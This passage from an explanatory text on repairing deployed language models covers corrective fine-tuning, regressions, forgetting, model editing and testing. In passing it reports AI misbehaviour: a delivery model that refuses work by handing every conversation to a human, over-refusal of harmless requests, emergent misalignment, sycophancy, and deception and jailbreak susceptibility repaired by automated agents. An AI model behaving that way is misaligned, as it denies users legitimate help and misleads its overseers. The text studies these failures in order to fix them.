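The correction may use only information that was available to the model at the time. In one example, a tool reported that a courier had not picked up an order, and the model told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction removes this unsupported claim, but it can't add an order status learned later, because that would train the model to guess.

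The team then compared three ways of learning from the same few hundred corrections. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected text ruined the model, which began to call tools continuously. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, produced a model that passed every conversation to a human in the first turn. It completed 15.1% of simulated cases, down from 95.2% before the repair. Only 1.88% of its conversations contained a confirmed error, because it did so little in them.

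The method that worked was on-policy self-distillation. The model writes its own reply to the situation in which it failed. A frozen copy of the model then reads that reply with the diagnosis and the correction in its prompt. Training moves the model's probabilities for each next token towards the copy's. Where the correction makes no difference, the probabilities already match, so training changes little.

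Fixed text doesn't have this advantage. Suppose the correction begins "I'm sorry to hear that", but the model is more likely to write "Sorry about that" and gives "I'm" a probability of only 0.05. Ordinary fine-tuning assigns "I'm" a loss of −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and changes the weights to reduce it, although the wording has nothing to do with the error. With a few hundred examples, such incidental features can dominate the update. Jiang and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning had worked well at the start of the project, when they used about fifty times as many examples. Their comparison is therefore evidence about fine-tuning on small sets of corrections, not about fine-tuning in general.

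The company ran five rounds of this process between July and October 2026. It tested each version on the same 559 simulated cases and also compared customers' satisfaction with that of a separate group served by GPT-5.4 during the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases completed | Conversations with a confirmed error | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
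| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

Confirmed errors fell by more than two thirds over the five rounds, and satisfaction reached about GPT-5.4's level. The last two differences in satisfaction are not statistically significant. In 559 cases, the final round removed about twelve confirmed errors, but the model failed to complete about six more cases than before. The company accepted this because it judges versions by the average of the two measures.

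These results don't show how much the search for causes contributed. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the system identified the right cause, and engineers also repaired other parts of the service between versions. The controlled comparisons vary the training method but not the selection of failures. To measure this contribution, they would have to compare a model trained on every confirmed failure, including those caused by faulty tools and instructions, with one trained only on failures attributed to the model's own decisions.

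## How repeated corrections cause new errors and over-restriction

Companies correct a model in rounds, and each round starts from the weights left by the previous one. In the food-delivery system, the last round made confirmed errors rarer, but the model also completed fewer cases. Even if every corrective example is right and the model learns the intended rule without overfitting, the training can make answers to other requests worse, because the same weights produce all the model's answers.

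### How one correction changes another answer

A training step moves each weight against its slope on the example that engineers want to correct. To estimate the effect on a second case, multiply each weight's movement by its slope on that case, then add up the results. If **g**₁ and **g**₂ are the gradients of the two losses,

change in loss 2 ≈ −step size × (**g**₁ · **g**₂).

The correction also helps the second case if the dot product **g**₁ · **g**₂ is positive, and harms it if the dot product is negative. Researchers call this harm interference.

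In a model with two weights, suppose the loss gradient is (3, 1) for case 1, which the model gets wrong, and (−1, 2) for case 2, which it gets right. Correcting case 1 with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). Loss 1 changes by about −0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = −1.0, and loss 2 by about −0.1 × (3 × (−1) + 1 × 2) = +0.1. Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces loss 1 and increases loss 2.

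One such step does little harm. If the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer, a 0.1 rise in the loss multiplies *p* by about 0.90. Suppose case 2 starts at *p* = 0.90, and engineers correct a series of different errors that all conflict with case 2 to the same degree.

| Corrections | Rise in loss 2 | Probability of the right answer in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
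| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Corrections can do damage even if their effects on other cases don't all go in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 corrections raises or lowers the loss on an unrelated case by 0.1 at random. The changes partly cancel, so the typical net change is 0.1 × √100 = 1. Across many such cases, the average loss stays about the same. But in roughly one case in six, the loss rises by more than 1, which cuts the probability of the right answer by almost two thirds or more.

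*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tests this account on language models. The researchers trained a model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. It learned to answer many of these but began to miss some it had previously answered correctly. These new errors were concentrated among questions whose gradients conflicted most strongly with those of the training examples. The same forgetting occurred with low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

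### Answers that used to be right

Researchers who study model updates call a regression a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The paper compares two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy. A company that retrains from scratch should therefore expect regressions even if it makes no corrections.

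Updating a language model can also cause new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported that for some updates and tasks, more than 60% of cases were negative flips, where the new model does worse than the old one. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. Many occurred in summaries, which are scored on a continuous scale, so even a tiny drop can count as a flip.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter method on three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They asked each model 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

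| Update | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
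| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu randomly swapped the version labels and repeated the analysis, they almost never found a reliable change, so noise can't explain these shares. But they deliberately left out tests that the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, and easier requests would probably show fewer changes. Some of the losses depend on what counts as an error. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions almost vanished when the grader ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice those differences, but they could break a program that reads the model's output.

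Smaller open models changed by similar amounts. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, answers got reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, with a net gain of 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics but better in law, economics and psychology. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, answers got worse on 12.7% of the questions, though Cacioli's check shows that chance could have produced that many.

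All these figures compare whole versions, which differ by far more than a few hundred corrections. The counts show how much change an average can hide, but we can't use them to determine how many regressions corrections cause.

### Abilities outside the corrections

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that the corrections did not target. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, adapted a pretrained image network to a new task by training either all its weights or only its last layer. They tested both methods on ten datasets with a distribution shift, such as sketches in place of photographs. Training all the weights gave higher accuracy on images like the training examples (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on the shifted ones (59% against 66%).

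A model with three weights shows why. It computes

output = *v* × (*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂),

where *v* is the last layer and *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from pretraining. All three start at 1, and the right answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. In every fine-tuning example, *x*₂ happens to be 0.

If training changes only *v*, then *v* reaches 2 and the model is right for every input. If training changes all the weights in small steps, *v* and *b*₁ rise together until their product is 2, with each at about 1.41. The slope for *b*₂ is zero when *x*₂ is zero, so *b*₂ stays at 1. The model then fits every training example, but it gives 1.41 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1). Fine-tuning has distorted the ratio of *b*₁ to *b*₂, which pretraining had set correctly.

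Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the last layer first and then all the weights, so that little error remains to change the earlier layers. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on images like the training data and by 10 points on images from a different distribution. The theory assumes that the last layer is new and starts from random or zero weights. Engineers who correct a language model usually keep its last layer, so they may see less of this distortion. Full fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were poor or the distribution shift was small.

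In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 language models before and after further training. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, because recalling one new fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also subtracted the number of these changes that guessing would produce. If a model guesses at random on yes/no questions both before and after training, 25% of the answers will appear to be forgotten.

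Most of the forgetting was low to moderate, and it was highest for questions about culture and general knowledge. Performance in mathematics and logic often improved. Some of the forgetting was probably not a loss of knowledge. After extra training on code, for example, a model might answer a question about a US president and then add program code that obscured the answer. Engineers can sometimes recover such answers with a better prompt.

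Forgetting can be much worse when a model learns one narrow subject after another. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3 model on medical questions lowered its score on school mathematics by 32.5 points. Selecting the training examples by their gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-restriction is interference that pushes a model toward refusal. When engineers find harmful requests that a model answered and train it to refuse them, the model also starts to refuse harmless requests that share some of the same features.

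Suppose a model refuses a request when its score exceeds 1. The word "kill" adds 0.3 to the score and a reference to a person adds 0.5, so a question about how to kill a neighbour scores 0.8, and the model answers it. Engineers add the question to the training data with a refusal as the correct response. Because the question contains both features, training raises both weights, say by 0.2 each. The question now scores 1.2, and the model refuses it. Each later round corrects other violent requests that the model answered, and adds another 0.2 to the weight on "kill". After four rounds in total, that weight is 1.1, so the model refuses to explain how to kill weeds, even though every label was correct and no training example mentioned weeds.

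Because most requests are harmless, even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many users. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. If a correction stops 300 more of the harmful requests but also makes the model refuse 0.5% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests. A test set of only harmful requests would show the improvement but miss these refusals. XSTest and OR-Bench are public tests that measure mistaken refusals using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To tell whether a correction caused the refusals, engineers need to run the same requests on the model from before the correction.

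After one attempted correction, the food-delivery model passed every conversation to a human, which is an extreme case of over-restriction. In a milder case, Tülu 3 generated text denying that Franklin invented the lightning rod.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) counts a right answer withheld out of caution as a negative flip. Its method, ReFrain, leaves the model that answers questions unchanged and adds a veto that withholds doubtful answers. The researchers set the veto's threshold on held-out images to limit how many right answers it blocks. Engineers could loosen such a threshold without retraining, which is harder to do when the caution comes from training and is spread across the weights.

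### Bad car advice and its repair

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand wrong answers about one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests about a single subject, such as car maintenance or health, each paired with a wrong answer. When a user needed money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause this change. Another team had earlier discovered the effect, called emergent misalignment, by training a model to write insecure code.

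Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder and found that one of its latents was much more active after fine-tuning on bad data. In ordinary text, this latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced them. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters. Strengthening a bad character may be an easy way to make wrong car advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice on other subjects.

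The repair spread just as widely. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the model trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on the main test after 30 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, or 120 examples. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% after 35 steps. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

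A small set of corrections can improve a model's behavior well outside the subject they cover, but errors in that set can do harm just as widely. In training data that mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment. For code, it took 75%. GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned even after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless, ordinary text written by people.

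Wang and colleagues caution that their quick repair may not work for other kinds of misbehaviour. Their model learned its fault in one short round of fine-tuning, and a fault learned in pretraining may be harder to remove.

### Mixing in old cases

The most direct way to protect old answers is to keep training on them, which researchers call replay. In the two-weight example, suppose each step uses error 1 and case 2 together. The combined gradient is (3, 1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 3). Loss 1 now falls by about 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 1 × 3) = 0.9, a tenth less than with error 1 alone. Loss 2, for the old case, falls by about 0.1 × (−1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 0.4 instead of rising.

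Engineers can also remove only the part of the step that would harm case 2. This replaces (3, 1) with (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with (−1, 2) is zero, so loss 2 doesn't change. Loss 1 falls by 0.98. Both methods protect only the cases engineers include and cases with similar gradients.

Companies that fine-tune another developer's model usually don't have its training data. They can instead use robust self-training, in which the old model labels ordinary inputs. This method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in the experiment with pixel changes.

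Other methods reduce forgetting without old data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the last-layer weights that give each token its score. The affected weights belonged to tokens that rarely occurred in the new data. Every training step lowers the scores of all tokens except the right one, so the score of a token that never appears is repeatedly lowered and never raised. A small change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without slowing the new learning. Editing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be in place from the start of training.

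In the experiment with medical questions, the Qwen3 model scored 61.8% in mathematics after training on examples chosen by their gradients, compared with 44.1% after ordinary training. It scored 53.4% after training on randomly chosen examples, so about half of the benefit may have come from training on fewer examples.

### Staying close to the old model

Engineers can also limit how far the model's outputs move, instead of protecting chosen cases. Yan and colleagues penalised differences between the new classifier's scores and the old one's, with extra weight on images that the old one had got right. When they retrained a small classifier, this reduced the negative flip rate, the share of images that the old classifier got right and the new one got wrong, from 6.44% to 2.35%. The overall error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving those images more weight in training, without the penalty,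 reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.72%.

A common measure of how far the outputs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One form of it sums, over all possible answers,

new probability × ln(new probability / old probability).

Suppose the shop's assistant model has three possible replies about returns, two of which are correct. One repair is to fine-tune the model on a reply written by an employee. Another is to use reinforcement learning to reward the model for any correct reply it generates.

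| Reply | Old model | Fine-tuned on the employee's reply | Rewarded for any right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns are free for 30 days" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "You have 30 days" (the employee's) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Returns are free for 60 days" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the old model | – | 2.30 | 0.92 |

Both repaired models always answer correctly. But fine-tuning also made the assistant stop using a good wording, while the reward kept the two correct replies in their original proportion and so changed the model less.

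In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions using both methods, then compared versions that did equally well on the new task. The versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost a great deal.

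The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, with each answer weighted by its probability under the old model. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Engineers can measure the divergence on their corrective examples without knowing which old abilities to test.

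Reinforcement learning was not essential. In the toy network, fine-tuning on the set of correct labels closest to the old model's outputs caused even less forgetting. In the language model, it was enough to sample the model's own answers and train on the correct ones. Engineers can do the same with corrections if the model sometimes answers correctly. The food-delivery team's self-distillation does not need the model to answer correctly on its own, because the frozen copy that guides it has the correction in its prompt.

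Harmon and colleagues, however, found similar forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They compared finished models that differed in many other ways, so Shenfeld's controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method itself, while Harmon's is better evidence about what happens in existing training pipelines. Sheng and Lu (2026) point out in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that researchers also disagree about how reliably KL divergence predicts forgetting. A small divergence doesn't protect against a bad reward, either. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong advice.

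Another option is to keep the old model running for some requests. Sheng and Lu sent it the 10% that seemed most likely to have regressed. In the three updates they highlight, this caught 29% to 40% of the regressions when they used the better warning signal for each update. But it also sent back requests that only the new model got right, and there was a clear net gain in just one case, of 1.8 points. Averaging the old and new weights, known as model merging, did not reliably reduce forgetting in Harmon's comparisons.

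### Whether larger models suffer less

Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot somewhat less, both after training on a specialised subject and after learning to follow instructions. But they also cite an earlier experiment by Luo's team in which larger models forgot more. Shenfeld and colleagues used a model with 3 billion weights in their main language-model experiments, and say it is unknown whether their result holds for the largest systems. Han and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion weights.

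Large models regress too. Answers to between 4.4% and 15.0% of Xu and Wu's questions got reliably worse from one OpenAI flagship model to the next, and Cacioli found 10.3% for Llama models with 8 billion weights. The two studies used different questions and criteria, so we can't tell from these figures which models are more stable. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same series of small corrections to models of several sizes and count the regressions after each round.

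## Choosing a repair and testing whether it worked

Corrective training can damage answers that used to be right, so engineers have reason to compare it with repairs that are faster or easier to undo. The table lists seven repairs with rough times, which assume that the engineers already know what to change.

| Repair | Time needed | What it affects | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Every request | Errors that the update had corrected come back |
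| Prompt instruction | Minutes to hours | Every request sent with that prompt | The model follows it inconsistently or applies it too widely |
| Output filter, which blocks or replaces certain outputs | Hours to days | Outputs that match the filter | It misses rewordings and blocks correct answers |
| Weight editing, which calculates a change to a few weights directly | Minutes to hours | Ideally a single fact | The edit works in a benchmark but not in ordinary use |
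| Steering the activations | Days to find the direction, then immediate | Every request while it is on | Other behaviours change, or the text becomes incoherent |
| Corrective training | Days to weeks | Potentially every answer | The model learns the wrong rule or forgets something else |
| Removing the data or reward at fault and retraining | Weeks to months | Everything the model learns in the repeated training | The diagnosis was wrong, or something else teaches the same fault |

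A rollback requires no diagnosis, so it is a good first step when an update has caused serious harm and nobody knows why. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a rollback can't remove a fault that the earlier version also had. The earlier version also has to work with the current tools, documents and prompt, and if the company has changed any of these since the update, nobody has tested the combination.

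A prompt instruction is easy to withdraw if it does harm, but the tendency it suppresses stays in the weights and can reappear in any product that uses the same model without the instruction. OpenAI's instruction against goblins, for example, applied only to Codex.

Filters are easiest to write for outputs with a fixed form. Suppose the shop blocks every reply that contains both "return" and "60 days". The filter stops the sentence the customer complained about, but it misses the same error written as "two months" and blocks correct replies such as "Returns are free for 30 days, and refunds can take up to 60 days." A blocked reply leaves the customer without an answer, so the shop also needs a fallback, such as a second attempt by the model or a human agent. A filter makes the most sense when a wrong output would do much more harm than a missing one.

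Removing the data or reward at fault comes closest to fixing the root cause, but a team may need something faster while it prepares to retrain the model. The shop could add a temporary instruction to its prompt today and later fine-tune the model again without the 300 old conversations. When the retrained model is ready, the engineers should test it with and without the instruction. Otherwise they won't know whether the retraining worked, and the instruction may stay in the prompt for years because nobody knows whether it is still needed.

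### Editing one fact in the weights

Retraining a whole model to change one fact seems wasteful, so researchers have looked for ways to rewrite the fact directly. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov published in 2022. It treats one table of weights in a middle layer, **W**, as a lookup. The input is a list of activations, **k**, that represents a subject such as a company. Multiplying **k** by **W** gives another list, **Wk**, which carries facts about the company to later layers.

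Suppose the company has a new chief executive. ROME makes the edit in three steps:

1. It runs several texts that mention the company and averages the activations at the end of the company's name, which gives **k**.
2. It uses gradients to find the list **v** that would make the model answer with the new executive's name.
3. It changes **W** so that **k** produces **v**, while changing the outputs for other subjects as little as possible.

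The last step has an exact solution:

new **W** = **W** + (**v** − **Wk**)(**C**⁻¹**k**)ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k**).

The table **C** records how strongly each direction of the input appears in ordinary text. Suppose **W** has only two weights and one output, the company's **k** is (1, 1), and the output has to rise by 1. In ordinary text, the two inputs are unrelated, and their average squares are 1 and 9. Then **C**⁻¹**k** is (1, 1/9) and **k**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k** is 10/9, so the first weight rises by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. Robust self-training divided the correction in the same proportion in the three-weight model, because it also avoided changing ordinary outputs.

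The edit still has side effects. It raises the output for another subject, whose input is (0, 3), by 0.3, although that output should have stayed the same. The engineers also have to choose which layer to edit, and activation patching is a poor guide to which layer will work best.

Early tests of such methods reported almost perfect success. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual way of scoring edits with a more realistic one. In the usual way, the model is given the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each next one. Suppose the right answer is "New York City" and the edited model would begin with "Chicago". The first token is marked wrong, but the model is then given "New", after which "York" is easy to predict. The model gets no such help when it answers a user, so a wrong first token leads to a wrong answer. Even if the model gets each of three tokens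 right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct, it gets the whole answer right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

The table shows results for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on QAEdit, a set of question-answering edits. The researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | Same question, benchmark scoring | Same question, realistic scoring | Reworded question, benchmark scoring | Reworded question, realistic scoring |
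|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning variant (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT, a successor of ROME | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |
| MEND, which trains a second network to make edits | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |

ROME's edits failed on two in five of the exact questions they were meant to correct, and on nearly three in five when the wording changed. How edits are scored can also change which method looks best. On another set of questions, ZsRE, the fine-tuning variant scored 100% and ROME 96.4% with the benchmark's scoring, but with realistic scoring ROME scored 74.1% and the fine-tuning variant 56.2%.

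Editing a fresh copy of the model each time also makes editing look better than it might in production, because a company that made hundreds of edits would have to make them in the same model, where their side effects could add up. For a return limit or an executive's name, a line in the prompt is easier to check and update than an edit.

### Three sets of cases

The editing results show how much a verdict on a repair can depend on the test. A useful test of a repair needs three sets of cases:

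- **The original failures.** If these still fail, the repair hasn't worked. If they succeed, the model may have memorised them.
- **Unseen variants.** These resemble the failures, but nobody has used them to train the model or choose the repair. They test whether the model learned the rule.
- **Requests that used to work.** These reveal regressions.

Engineers have to separate the variants carefully to keep them unseen. Suppose software rewords 20 failures in 25 ways each, and the engineers randomly choose 400 of the 500 results for training. Almost every remaining case has a near-copy in the training data, so a model that memorised the 20 questions could still do well. Holding out whole products, languages or kinds of wording for testing is better. Like corrective examples, the variants should include similar questions with different answers.

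A test set can't contain every request that used to work. A random sample of ordinary traffic covers the common ones, but engineers should add rare requests where an error would be serious. They should also run the unrepaired model on the same cases a second time. If it gets three of 1,000 previously right answers wrong only because its outputs are sampled randomly, and the repaired model also gets three wrong, the repair probably did no harm.

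Suppose the shop compares three repairs, with these invented results:

| Repair | Original failures corrected (of 20) | Unseen variants right (of 200) | Earlier right answers still right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the prompt | 18 | 170 | 996 |
| Fine-tuning on the 20 failures | 20 | 110 | 960 |
| Fine-tuning again without the old conversations | 19 | 184 | 991 |

Fine-tuning on the failures looks best if the engineers test only those failures. To compare the repairs properly, they have to weight the results by traffic. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests a day and, before the repair, answered all 1,000 requests of the failing kind wrongly and the rest correctly. Fine-tuning on the failures would correct 550 answers a day but make 3,960 correct ones wrong. The prompt line would correct 850 and make 396 wrong, while removing the old conversations would correct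 920 and make 891 wrong.

The prompt line therefore gives the largest net gain, although removing the conversations corrects more of the failures. Net gain counts all errors equally. If a wrong return limit costs the shop much more than other errors typically do, the engineers should give it more weight, and they might then choose a different repair.

A failure that existing tests missed also shows a gap in those tests. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in an assessment that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The company could not identify a single root cause, but it found that the biased reasoning behind the behaviour had become less common in later models. It offers some evidence for its hypothesis that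 changes to the training environments caused this improvement, but does not yet have a firm explanation.

### What a clean test proves

If a repaired model passes every test case, its failure rate may still be above zero. As with replays, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss a failure with rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* trials produce no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

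Even one failure makes the test much longer. The engineers then need more trials in total to support the same claim:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |

The engineers have to choose the number of trials before they start testing. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

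The trials must also be independent draws from the requests the claim is about. If engineers run 300 prompts 100 times each, they get 30,000 results but may have much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would give. If each prompt either always fails or never does, they have effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Prompts the engineers wrote themselves may also be easier than those users send.

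Automatic graders also make mistakes. If a grader misses a fifth of the failures, 30,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as about 24,000 correctly graded ones, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 8,000 on the failure rate. If it wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, people will have to check about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials.

Engineers can test a repair with far fewer trials if they know which group of requests the failure belongs to. Suppose the fault can occur only in Spanish questions about returns, which make up 1% of the traffic. To show that it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all requests, the engineers only have to show that it affects fewer than 1 in 100 of these questions, which takes about 300 trials without a failure. But if the fault also occurs in other requests, the smaller test won't detect it there.

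### Using the same test again and again

Engineers usually test several repairs, keep the best, adjust it and test again, often on the same cases. The chosen repair's score on those cases is then too high on average, because they picked it partly for results that were due to chance.

Suppose 20 repairs each correct 80% of all possible variants, and the engineers test them on 100 cases. Each measured score has a standard error of

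√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores will be about 87% on average. On a fresh set of cases, the chosen repair will score about 80% again. With 2,500 cases, the standard error is only 0.8 points, and the winner's average score is about 81.5%.

The usual remedy is to divide the held-out cases into two parts. Engineers use one part as often as they like to choose a repair, and the other only once, to test the chosen repair. If that repair fails and they make changes, they need new cases for the next final test. A company with steady traffic can collect these from recent requests.

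However, there is good evidence that reusing a test does less harm than this calculation suggests. By 2019, researchers had been choosing their methods on the same public test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published that year, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them.

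Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The classifiers ranked in almost the same order on the old and new images, and an improvement on the old images generally went with a larger one on the new images. If reuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, recent improvements should have largely disappeared on the new images. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that overfitting to the old test sets was not the main cause.

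One likely reason is that different classifiers make many of the same mistakes. D'Amour's copies of ResNet-50, for example, agreed on most ordinary photographs. When candidates mostly succeed and fail on the same cases, their scores rise and fall together, so luck inflates the best score less than in the calculation that assumed independent errors.

The result is only partly reassuring for someone repairing a deployed model, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the ImageNet set has 50,000, while an engineer may have a few hundred variants of a failure. Engineers also look at the individual cases that still fail and write the next repair to correct them, which fits the repair to the test more closely than comparing overall scores does. The food-delivery team reused its simulated cases in every round, so its customer ratings were a valuable second check.

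### Repairs by automated researchers

The risk of overfitting to a test grows when software can try repairs much faster than people can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents running on Claude to repair ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The agents proposed a repair, tested it and used the results to propose another. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

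In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an earlier agent that automated a similar process, fine-tuning models with little human help. They reported fewer failures involving sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

Chen's team judged a repair by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of this gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model behaved honestly in 60% of cases, the automated researchers' repair would raise this to 94% and the human researchers' repair to 68%. The automated researchers found their repairs through iterative testing, so part of their advantage may come from the number of attempts. Starting them with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results.

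The team checked for overfitting in three ways. For all ten faults, it tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used. It also ran Petri, an open-source tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model in simulated multi-turn conversations, and applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used to develop them. The improvements carried over in all three tests, which makes it unlikely that the agents had merely found a way to score well on particular questions.

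All the repairs were forms of post-training, and the agents could change both the training data and the training method. The main results combine both kinds of change, so they don't show how many of the ten repairs depended on new data. They also include no comparison with a rollback, a filter or an edit to the weights.

The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important restriction, because public benchmarks already existed for these faults. Engineers who have only a handful of complaints must first build a benchmark, which includes finding the group of failures and deciding what the right answers are. Chen and colleagues also say the methods largely preserved general capability, which is a looser requirement than passing a regression test.

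### Waymo's cars and school buses

A system can still fail in production after its repair passes testing. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, where state laws require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

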